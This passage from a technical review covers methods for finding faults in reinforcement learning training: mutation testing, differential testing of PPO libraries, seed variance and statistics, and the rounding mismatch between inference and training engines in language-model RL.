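1. Train ten agents with the original program, each with its own seed. The seed fixes the sequence of starting situations in training.
2. Plant the fault and train ten mutants with the same ten seeds. Each mutant now has a partner that trained on the same starting situations, at least until the shorter of the two runs ended.
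3. Run both agents of each pair on a set of test situations and count how often each succeeds. In CartPole, a situation consists of four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole.
4. Apply Fisher's exact test to the four counts. The pair counts as killed if *p* is below 0.05.
5. Drop the pairs in which the original failed more often than the mutant. The mutant is killed if at least half of the remaining pairs are.

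Suppose one pair produces these (invented) results on 50 test situations:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 47 | 3 |
| Mutant | 38 | 12 |

There are 15 failures in 100 runs. If the planted fault made no difference, they would fall on the two agents by chance, as if someone had dealt 100 cards, 15 of them marked, into two piles of 50. Fisher's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 12. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, it is

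*p* = 2 × [C(50, 0)C(50, 15) + C(50, 1)C(50, 14) + C(50, 2)C(50, 13) + C(50, 3)C(50, 12)] / C(100, 15) ≈ 0.023

The *p*-value is below 0.05, so the pair counts as killed. If the mutant had failed 10 times instead of 12, *p* would be about 0.07 and the pair would survive, even though it failed more than three times as often as the original.

If the original failed more often in two of the ten pairs, those two are dropped. If five of the remaining eight count as killed, the mutant is killed, because five is more than half of eight. Dropping pairs makes sense if a fault can only do harm, but it can also make mutants too easy to kill. For example, if a fault made training erratic and the mutant failed less often than the original in six pairs, it would be enough for two of the other four to count as killed.

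The choice of statistical test matters less than might be expected. Thomas and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 1,700 trained mutants using bootstrap sampling, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results many times. The two methods, bootstrap sampling and Fisher's test, agreed in 88% of cases.

Their tool, μPRL, plants eight kinds of fault, such as stopping training early, changing the discount factor or exploring at the wrong rate. It cannot plant most of the reward faults that Thomas and colleagues added to the list. They proposed mutants with a sparser or rescaled reward, but creating them requires knowing how each environment calculates its reward.

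### Easy tests and hard tests

A useful mutant should survive poor tests and die under good ones. Thomas and colleagues therefore compared two sets of test situations. The weak set held those that the original agent handled most comfortably, and the strong set held those in which a separate network predicted failure. They first discarded mutants that behaved like the original even in the training situations, and mutants so bad that they failed nearly everywhere. Sensitivity is then

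(share killed by strong tests − share killed by weak tests) / share killed by strong tests

It is 0 if the strong tests kill no more than the weak ones, and 1 if the weak tests kill nothing. The table shows averages across fault types. SAC and TQC are two more learning algorithms, Parking is a driving task, and Humanoid is a simulated robot.

| Task and algorithm | Killed by weak tests | Killed by strong tests | Sensitivity, μPRL | Sensitivity, RLMutation |
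| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, DQN | 66% | 71% | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| CartPole, PPO | 45% | 55% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 31% | 77% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 8% | 73% | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% | 0.80 | – |
| Parking, TQC | 3% | 53% | 0.96 | – |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% | 1.00 | – |
| Humanoid, TQC | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | – |

RLMutation's mutants hardly distinguish the two sets of tests. The weak tests already killed between 83% and 100% of them, leaving little for better tests to add. Tambon and colleagues had already noticed that some of their faults, including a wrong loss function and an observation that never updates, did so much damage that every test environment exposed them.

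The comparison is not entirely even. Thomas and colleagues used RLMutation's own definition of killing for its mutants and their own definition for μPRL's. They also trained the networks that picked the strong tests on μPRL's mutants, so those tests may be better suited to μPRL's mutants. These differences probably don't explain all of the large gap on LunarLander. The gap is small on CartPole, which much of the research on these faults uses.

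High sensitivity doesn't mean that the strong tests are good. Humanoid with SAC has a perfect score because the weak tests killed none of the faults that Thomas and colleagues planted in the agents, while the strong tests killed some, but only 17% on average.

Gou and Lu's experiments with corrupted observations, actions and rewards are also a form of mutation testing, and they tried a much stricter definition of killing a mutant. On one machine, their set-up always produces the same weights from the same seed, so they could compare the final weights of faulty and fault-free runs byte for byte. The weights differed in all 504 faulty runs on Pendulum and HalfCheetah, two simulated control tasks. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they differed in 195 of 207. In the other 12, the fault changed an observation that the training program never reads, so these mutants were equivalent for that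 program.

Comparing weights removes the need for statistics, but it requires a fault-free run, which the developer with the CartPole agent did not have.

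## Implementations of the same algorithm that behave differently

A developer who has no fault-free run to compare with may still have someone else's program for the same algorithm. Differential testing runs several programs on the same input and treats different outputs as a sign that at least one program has a fault. If one programmer writes `square` as `x * x` and another writes it as `x * 2`, the input 3 produces 9 and 6, which reveals a fault even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. The method doesn't show which program is at fault, and it misses mistakes that all the programs share.

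Engineers have long compared deep-learning libraries this way, but mostly one function or one network at a time, according to *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026). Comparing whole training runs is harder, because two correct reinforcement learning programs do not produce the same policy. Their random choices differ, and even with identical weights they can compute slightly different probabilities, as *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out. So the test has to compare the scores of many runs.

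### Five versions of PPO

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five implementations of PPO: OpenAI's original code, Baselines, and the versions in the libraries RLlib, Stable Baselines3, Tianshou and CleanRL. They gave all five the same settings, taken from the original work on PPO with one simplification to the network. With each one, they trained five agents on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 280 runs per implementation.

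They took each agent's mean reward over its last 100 training episodes and rescaled it so that random play gets 0 and a professional human tester gets 1:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines scored above 1, which counts as superhuman, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Unlucky seeds can't plausibly explain a gap that large over so many runs.

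Tianshou's developers traced the library's low result to a misleading code example in their repository. Hundal and colleagues had followed each library's examples closely, so the fault may have been in Tianshou's documentation rather than its PPO code. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO when the paper appeared, and Hundal and colleagues concede that they may have misconfigured RLlib.

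All five programs failed at Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games in which rewards are very rare. PPO is known to struggle with such games, so these failures probably don't come from a bug, but a bug shared by all five programs could produce the same result.

### Nine games where the good versions differed

Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines performed about equally well on average across all 56 games, but Hundal and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between them in nine individual games. The table gives mean rewards over five runs. The *p*-values come from an analysis of variance, which tests whether all three programs could have the same true mean. The last two columns show the results after Hundal and colleagues changed one setting in Baselines.

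| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | *p* | Baselines, changed | *p* after change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | < 0.001 | 848,218 | 0.09 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | < 0.001 | 914 | < 0.001 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | < 0.001 | −3.0 | 0.11 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 0.005 | 5,086 | 0.006 |
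| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | < 0.001 | 9,654 | 0.04 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 0.02 | 12.7 | 0.01 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | 0.009 | −3.9 | 1.00 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 0.02 | 72,581 | 0.03 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 0.01 | 6,686 | 0.008 |

The setting was the maximum length of an episode. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL get their games from the Gymnasium library, which by default stopped an episode after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. Baselines uses Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, whose default limit was higher. After Hundal and colleagues set the same limit in Baselines and retrained the agents, the differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis were no longer significant.

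The longer limit raised the score in Atlantis and lowered it in the two sports games. Hundal and colleagues attribute this to the limit's effect on training. Part of the difference may simply come from playing longer, since an agent that keeps scoring collects more points and one that keeps losing concedes more.

Hundal and colleagues found two other differences by reading the code. The programs clipped gradients (limited the size of each weight update) with different library functions, and Baselines averaged its gradients over several processes. They switched each off and trained again, but the scores still differed, so neither was the cause. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed out two more differences, in the handling of time limits and the clipping of value estimates, which might explain the remaining six games.

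Some of the six differences may be due to chance. In 56 tests with a threshold of 0.05, about three would come out significant by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which leaves only Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull significant. Chopper Command is the clearest unexplained case, because Baselines scored about a sixth as much as the other two with either limit.

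Defaults like the frame limit can change whenever a developer updates a library. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to simulators, comparing eleven releases of Gym and Gymnasium in pairs on five simple tasks.

### Why a single run is no test

The same implementation can behave differently when only the random seed changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, to make HalfCheetah run, varying only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (*t* = −9.09, *p* = 0.0016, averaged over training).

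This shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the most uneven split will nearly always look significant. Still, a researcher with only five runs can't know whether they are typical. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper.

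The same spread makes it hard to test a change to the code. Suppose a developer trains five agents, edits the program, and trains five more. The edit contains a mistake that costs 10 points on average. The (invented) scores are:

| | Scores | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the edit | 48, 62, 70, 78, 92 | 70 |
| After the edit | 39, 52, 64, 71, 79 | 61 |

A developer who trained only one agent before the edit and one after it could have got any of 25 pairs of scores. The faulty version scores higher in 10 of them, so the mistake would have a 40% chance of looking like an improvement.

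With all ten scores, the developer can calculate a bootstrap interval for the difference between the means:

1. Draw five scores at random from the first row, putting each one back before drawing the next. This might give 48, 62, 70, 70 and 92, with a mean of 68.4.
2. Do the same with the second row. This might give 39, 64, 71, 71 and 79, with a mean of 64.8.
3. Subtract the first mean from the second and write down the result, here −3.6.
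4. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the results, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining differences run from about −27 to 9, so these runs are consistent with both a harmless edit and a loss of 25 points. Because the interval includes zero, a regression test that required clear evidence of a drop would pass the faulty program.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the five scores as representative of everything the program might produce, and five scores rarely are. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs. The interval based on Student's *t*-distribution, which allows for small samples but assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, goes from −33 to 15. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023)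 recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but adds that it generally needs more data and that the *t* interval can be better where its assumptions hold.

With this much spread, the developer would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point loss, but only about six to detect a 30-point loss. A test with only a few runs can therefore catch faults that severely harm training but miss smaller ones, which can stay in the code for years.

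Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat, but it does not solve this problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it does not show how the program would perform with other seeds, and that a particular seed may favour one program over another.

### The interquartile mean

Researchers usually test an algorithm on many tasks, which gives them more scores, but they then have to decide how to average them. A single game can dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues mention two agents that reached more than 50 times the human score on the game James Bond.

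They recommend the interquartile mean. It pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Take eight invented scores from two games with four runs each:

0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 50

The ordinary mean is 6.75, almost all of it from one run. The interquartile mean is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.6. The median also resists the outlier, but it uses only the middle of the ranking and varies more between sets of runs. When Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, they found that reliable comparisons of medians would take 50 to 100 runs per game.

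The interquartile mean suits comparisons between algorithms, but it can miss bugs because it ignores how bad the worst runs are. If a bug reduced the score of the 0.2 run to 0, the interquartile mean would still be 0.6, though it would fall to 0.425 if the same thing happened to the run that scored 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, which would show either failure.

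Resampling the runs separately within each game gives a confidence interval for the combined score. Hundal and colleagues used this method, so five runs per game were enough to compare the libraries, with 280 scores for each. Their results for individual games still depend on five runs per library.

### A conclusion that changed with the library

Researchers often treat implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that did so, mostly from two large conferences in 2023. Some took an algorithm from a different library than the original, and others used two implementations of one algorithm in the same set of experiments.

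To see if this matters, they repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, which recommended settings for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force on a joint. They used the Stable Baselines3 implementation of DDPG and trained five agents on HalfCheetah for each setting.

| Setting | Best in the 2017 study | With Stable Baselines3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network size | Two layers of 400 and 300 units | No better than two layers of 100 |
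| Reward scale | 1 (no rescaling) | No clear winner among three |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |

Hundal and colleagues conclude that swapping the implementation was enough to flip two of the three outcomes. That seems too strong, because they compared their new runs with the published results instead of rerunning the old implementation, so the seeds changed along with the code. Both flips also rest on not finding a difference, and with five runs per setting it is easy to miss a real one.

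There is better evidence for the broader claim that implementations of the same algorithm can perform differently. Henderson and colleagues had already run three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. For DDPG, the three averages were 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. Each average also comes from five runs, but the gaps are large compared with the spread between runs.

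### Design choice or fault

A published algorithm leaves many details for the programmer to decide. For example, DQN takes the last few frames of a game as input, but at the start of an episode there are no earlier frames. Hundal and colleagues found that Stable Baselines3 fills the gap with copies of the first frame, while Dopamine, a library from Google, fills it with zeros. Neither choice is wrong, but other undocumented differences between libraries may be bugs rather than design choices.

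Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, provide some support for this view. They listed nine details in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate during training. They regard these as intentional changes to the algorithm. To measure the effect, they trained PPO and TRPO with and without such details, at least 80 agents for each combination, on three simulated robots:

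| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, PPO with the details scores 470 points higher than plain TRPO. Removing the details from PPO lowers its score by 371 points, leaving a lead of 99. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details scores highest of the four, but this comparison slightly favors TRPO because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for it and used OpenAI's standard ones for PPO.

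They also trained a version of PPO without clipping, which is supposed to be the algorithm's main innovation. On all three robots, this version with well-chosen implementation details did better than PPO with clipping but without those details. Schulman and colleagues had found clipping essential in their own tests, so the importance of any one part of the algorithm seems to depend on the code around it.

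These results also show what is wrong with calling every detail a choice. Anyone who read that PPO beats TRPO, and who didn't know about the details, would have credited the wrong part of the program. The programmers may have chosen each detail deliberately, but the comparison was still faulty. (Engstrom and colleagues thank a colleague for finding a bug in their own first implementation of both algorithms, so even people studying this problem make ordinary mistakes.)

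A better test is whether the code does what its users have been told it does. The frame limit passes this test as a Gym setting because Gym allows any limit. It fails when someone publishes a comparison of Baselines and CleanRL as if the conditions were equal. Tianshou's misleading example fails because people rely on examples to show correct use. Filling missing frames with zeros is harmless as long as the library documents it.

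Hundal and colleagues think the differences they found were oversights rather than decisions. But intention is a poor test of whether a difference is a bug, because users have the same problem either way and a deliberate convention can turn out to be a mistake. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes such a convention in language-model training. All the popular open-source versions of PPO averaged the loss in a way that depended on the length of the model's answers, which biased training. *Rollout Cards* credits the removal of this bias with gains of 7.3 and 15.7 points over two earlier models on a mathematics exam. Differential testing would have missed the bias because all these versions shared it.

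Some researchers now avoid part of this difficulty by implementing every algorithm they compare in one codebase. *ANO* (2026) did this for five algorithms, including PPO and TRPO, which all used the same networks, data handling and evaluation. This prevents differences in default settings from skewing the comparison, though a bug in the shared code can still favour one algorithm over another.

### Watching training for warning signs

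Differential testing needs a second implementation and a lot of computing. A cheaper approach is to watch one training run for signs of trouble. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, built a tool that attaches to a training program, records its rewards, actions and weights, and prints a warning when something looks wrong. Its checks include:

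- The agent repeats the same action more than 10 times in an episode.
- The exploration rate falls too fast or does not fall steadily.
- The program does not copy the main network into the target network when an update is due.
- One update changes the network's output on a fixed set of inputs too much (a KL divergence of 0.1 or more).
- The rewards still fluctuate strongly in the last fifth of training.

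Bouchoucha and colleagues tried RLExplorer on 11 programs from Stack Overflow that contained 12 known faults. It diagnosed 10 of the faults, or 83%, and made the programs 16% slower on average. With only 12 faults, the true diagnosis rate could be between about 52% and 98%. One of the two faults it missed was in the calculation of the discounted reward, which RLExplorer does not check because there are many valid ways to implement it.

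Bouchoucha and colleagues also asked 15 people with experience of reinforcement learning to find five faults planted in a CartPole program. The participants found an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes by hand, then 3.13 in 10 minutes with RLExplorer. The tool probably helped, but everyone used it second, after 15 minutes with the same program. A fair test would have let half of them start with it. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, which a developer with a real bug would not know.

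The more important gap, which Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could not measure how often RLExplorer warns about correct code. Every program in both tests contained a fault, and many of the warning signs also occur in healthy training. For example, an agent that balances a pole well may push the cart the same way several times in a row, and one that has mastered a simple game may repeat the same moves in every episode. Running RLExplorer on the three PPO programs that did well in the Atari comparison would be a reasonable first test for false alarms.

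## Language-model training in which two engines disagree about one policy

Most programs that train large language models with reinforcement learning contain two implementations of the same policy. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the answers. A training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, then calculates the probability of each token in those answers and updates the weights. This division saves time because the inference engine is built for fast generation, and *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which generation took about 80% of each training step.

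After each update, the program copies the new weights to the inference engine. With the same weights and the same text, both engines should give every token the same probability, but the probabilities sometimes differ. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B began a sentence with "The problem states that". When the training engine processed the same sentence, it gave the highest probability after "states" to a colon and a line break.

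The disagreement comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, even when every addition is rounded correctly. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 from left to right gives 1, because 1.003 rounds back to 1 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078.

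The engines add in different orders because the inference engine writes one token at a time, while the training engine processes the whole answer at once. An inference engine may also switch kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip) depending on how many requests it is handling. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. When a training engine recalculated the token probabilities, only 1.0% to 47.7% matched the inference engine's exactly.

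Each engine can therefore meet its specification and pass all its tests. The fault is the training program's assumption that both engines implement the same policy.

### Why the update is biased

Write π for the policy as the training engine computes it and μ for the policy as the inference engine computes it. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change the weights in the direction

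E[*R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)], with answers *y* drawn from π

Here *R*(*y*) is the reward for an answer *y*, and ∇log π(*y*) is the direction that raises its log-probability fastest. The formula holds only if the answers come from π, but in practice they come from μ.

Suppose the model can answer only A or B. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.5, while the inference engine gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. (Real differences are usually much smaller.) Both answers earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If one adjustable weight sets the log-odds of A, ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The average update is then:

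- with answers from π: 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0
- with answers from μ: 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

The second update makes A more probable only because the inference engine picks A more often. If both answers earned −1, the update would make A less probable.

Many language models learn with GRPO, a variant of PPO that has the model answer each question several times and subtracts the group's average reward. In the example with A and B, this subtraction would remove the bias because both rewards would become 0. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the subtraction does not remove the bias partway through an answer. Once the model is on the way to a correct solution, its expected reward is above the group's average whichever of several good tokens comes next, so those tokens are in the same position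 as A and B.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a second problem, which they call the deployment gap, in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Training improves π, but users get their answers from μ, and the best weights for π may not be the best for μ.

### Importance ratios

The standard correction for samples from the wrong policy is to multiply each answer's contribution by its importance ratio:

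*w*(*y*) = π(*y*) / μ(*y*)

In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83 and B gets 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. The average update becomes 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0, which is the correct value.

This works badly for long answers, because an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 0.99, the answer's ratio is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, so it has almost no effect on training. With a ratio of 1.01 per token, the answer is weighted about 21,000 times and outweighs everything else. In practice, many of the differences cancel. If each token's ratio were 0.99 or 1.01 with equal probability and independently of the others, the answer's ratio would usually be between about 0.7 and 1.3. But a few large disagreements are enough to produce an extreme ratio.

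Researchers therefore limit the ratio to some maximum *C*, in one of two ways:

- Truncated importance sampling uses *C* in place of any larger ratio.
- Masked importance sampling replaces any ratio above *C* with 0.

With *C* = 3, truncation gives an answer whose ratio is 5 a weight of 3, while masking drops it. Both methods make updates steadier but bring back some bias. Qi and colleagues estimate that the versions built on GRPO also increase training computation by about 25%, because the training engine must process every answer once more to calculate the ratios.

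Another option is to correct each token separately. The ratio for a single token usually stays near 1, so the updates vary much less. But this corrects only the choice of a token given the text before it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier text also came from the inference engine, and its distribution stays uncorrected. In the 0.99 example, the last token gets a weight of 0.99, although the training engine would have reached that point only about 0.00004 times as often as the inference engine.

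Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that the error in an uncorrected gradient is at most a constant times *T*², where *T* is the length of the answer. The bound is quadratic because each token adds its own error and also raises the chance that the two policies have already diverged. Tripling the length therefore raises the bound ninefold, though the actual error may be far below it.

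### Rounding as the cause

Qi and colleagues blame BF16. A 16-bit number has to divide its bits between range and precision, and BF16 favours range:

| | BF16 | FP16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits for range | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for precision | 7 | 10 |
| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 66,000 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |

In FP16, 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 comes to 1.0059 in either order. But FP16 rounds very small gradients to zero, so the training program has to multiply the loss by a large number and then divide the gradients by it. Standard frameworks can do this automatically, and switching to FP16 takes only a few lines of code.

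To compare the formats, Qi and colleagues built a training task for which they knew roughly what score a sound program should reach. They had a small reasoning model attempt each problem in a maths collection 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The model can solve all of these, so training should bring it close to 100%. They treat a score below a high threshold, such as 95%, as a sign that the method is unreliable. This gives developers a test oracle for a whole training run, though only for this kind of task.

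| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, truncated per token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, masked per answer | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 in both engines | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The pairs of figures come from two training frameworks, verl and Oat. (In verl, Qi and colleagues also had to fix an ordinary bug in its version of GRPO.)

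FP16 helped because the two engines agreed more closely, with a mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller than in BF16. Before any training, the model scored almost the same on a competition maths exam in both formats (29.9% in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16). Training in BF16 was also stable when the inference engine used 32-bit numbers, but this made inference nearly three times slower.

### The learning rate as the cause

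Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion four months later. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems in BF16, and accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps. The mismatch and the size of the gradients rose at about the same time. Gradients should shrink once a model has learned most of what it can from its data, so the team suspected that noise was starting to dominate them.

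They then kept the mismatch low by reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. In their explanation, the expected progress from one update is proportional to the learning rate η, while the damage from noise is proportional to η². With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same progress takes ten times as many steps, but each step does a hundredth of the damage.

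A low learning rate from the start would slow training, so they looked for a sign of when to reduce it. The average answer suddenly became three to four times longer around step 110, well before the collapse. They halved the learning rate at regular intervals until it reached a tenth of its initial value. With the 4B model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, but 250 steps only delayed it. The 8B model's answers grew longer around step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. Zhang and colleagues recommend an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the answers lengthen, but that number comes from two related models and three intervals for each.

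They also repeated the experiment in FP16. Training collapsed much as before, and reducing the learning rate again prevented the collapse. They conclude that the mismatch is an optimization problem, not merely a matter of precision.

Smaller updates helped in the experiments, but this does not identify the cause, because smaller updates can reduce the harm from many kinds of error, including a biased gradient. Similarly, the racing agent that circled a marker would have finished its race after a change to the reward, the time limit or the discount factor alone.

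### Removing the mismatch completely

Developers can test more directly whether the mismatch causes a collapse by removing it entirely, leaving the rest of the training unchanged, and seeing whether the collapse still happens. The May 2026 experiments with a zero-mismatch reference did this with VeXact, an inference engine written for the purpose. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the FSDP training engine and always adds numbers in the same order, so each token gets exactly the same probability from both engines.

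The first pair of runs below used REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which makes one update from each batch of answers. The other runs used GRPO with several updates per batch.

| Model and method | Inference engine | Training reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | vLLM | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | VeXact | Rose to 0.753 |
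| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | vLLM, old probabilities recalculated | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, near zero after step 1,665 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | vLLM, old probabilities as reported | Fell to about 0.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | VeXact | Stayed near 0.93 |

The GRPO comparison gave the same result with two more seeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

GRPO uses PPO's clipped ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. In the first vLLM run with GRPO, the training engine recalculated the old probabilities. The ratio therefore starts at exactly 1 and doesn't reflect the mismatch between the engines, which still affects the data. The KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward fell by half, so monitoring the KL alone would not have revealed the problem.

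In the second run, the program used the probabilities vLLM had reported. These are the correct values for the formula, but the update still improves the training engine's version of the policy. In a separate test over ten training steps, the researchers checked whether each update made tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. With vLLM, the probability of 17.3% of tokens changed in the wrong direction, and with VeXact none did.

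If removing a suspected cause stops a collapse, that cause was necessary for it in that set-up, though other conditions may also have been necessary. If the collapse remains, something else is enough to produce it. Hundal and colleagues ruled out gradient averaging this way in their comparison of PPO libraries. Applying an importance ratio is a weaker test because it compensates for the mismatch without removing it. If training still collapses, the developer cannot tell whether the mismatch was harmless or the compensation inadequate.

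VeXact removes every kind of disagreement at once, so a stable run with it doesn't show whether rounding or an ordinary bug caused the collapse. Li and colleagues list several kinds of disagreement that have nothing to do with rounding. For example, an inference engine may discard unlikely tokens before choosing one but report the probabilities from before it discarded them. Converting an answer to text and back can also split it into different tokens.

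Developers can also tune corrections against a reference. Here, truncating the ratio per token and rejecting whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch came close to the VeXact run. The researchers note that without the reference, developers have to largely guess the thresholds.

### Where the largest disagreements come from

The mismatch is especially severe in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts score almost the same, a rounding difference in the last digit can change which one the router picks, so the two engines process the token with different weights.

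Yu and colleagues measured this in one mixture-of-experts model and one dense model, which always uses all its weights. They compared the log-probabilities that two engines computed for the same candidate tokens. The two values differed by more than 0.5 for 9.87% of the candidates in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.003% in the dense model. The engines used the same experts in all 24 layers for only 8% of the tokens examined. The disagreements were larger when more layers used different experts, but even when every layer matched, they were about three times as large as in the dense model. Different expert choices for earlier tokens may explain part of that difference.

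They also found a weakness in limiting every ratio to the same maximum. Suppose the training engine's odds for a token are twice the inference engine's. If the token's probability in the training engine is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.01, but if it is 0.1, the ratio is 1.9. A fixed limit therefore acts mostly on tokens the model was unsure about, even if the engines disagree just as much about the others. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), uses the limit 1 + 2.3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability in the training engine. The limit is about 3.1 for *p* = 0.1 and 1.02 for *p* = 0.99.

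The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks over three seeds:

| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Truncated per token, *C* = 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

FP16 hardly helped here. But on average the uncorrected models also improved, so these results say little about whether FP16 prevents a collapse.

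A badly chosen correction can be worse than none. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed limit from 2 to 1.13 for Qwen1.5-MoE, the average score fell to 8.9. When they also raised small ratios in CIS, it fell to 6.0. Both are below the 28.9 the model scored before training.

### Which findings fit together

Most of these results are compatible if a collapse requires both a disagreement between the engines and updates large enough for the effects of that disagreement to build up. FP16 reduces the disagreement, VeXact removes it, and a lower learning rate makes the updates smaller. Any of the three could then prevent a collapse.

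Coarse rounding seems to do little harm as long as both engines round the same way. Xin and colleagues repeated the BF16 recipe with two engines that agreed exactly, and training stayed stable, whereas the ordinary GRPO run collapsed. This result makes it harder to defend the claim by Qi and colleagues that floating-point precision itself is the root cause.

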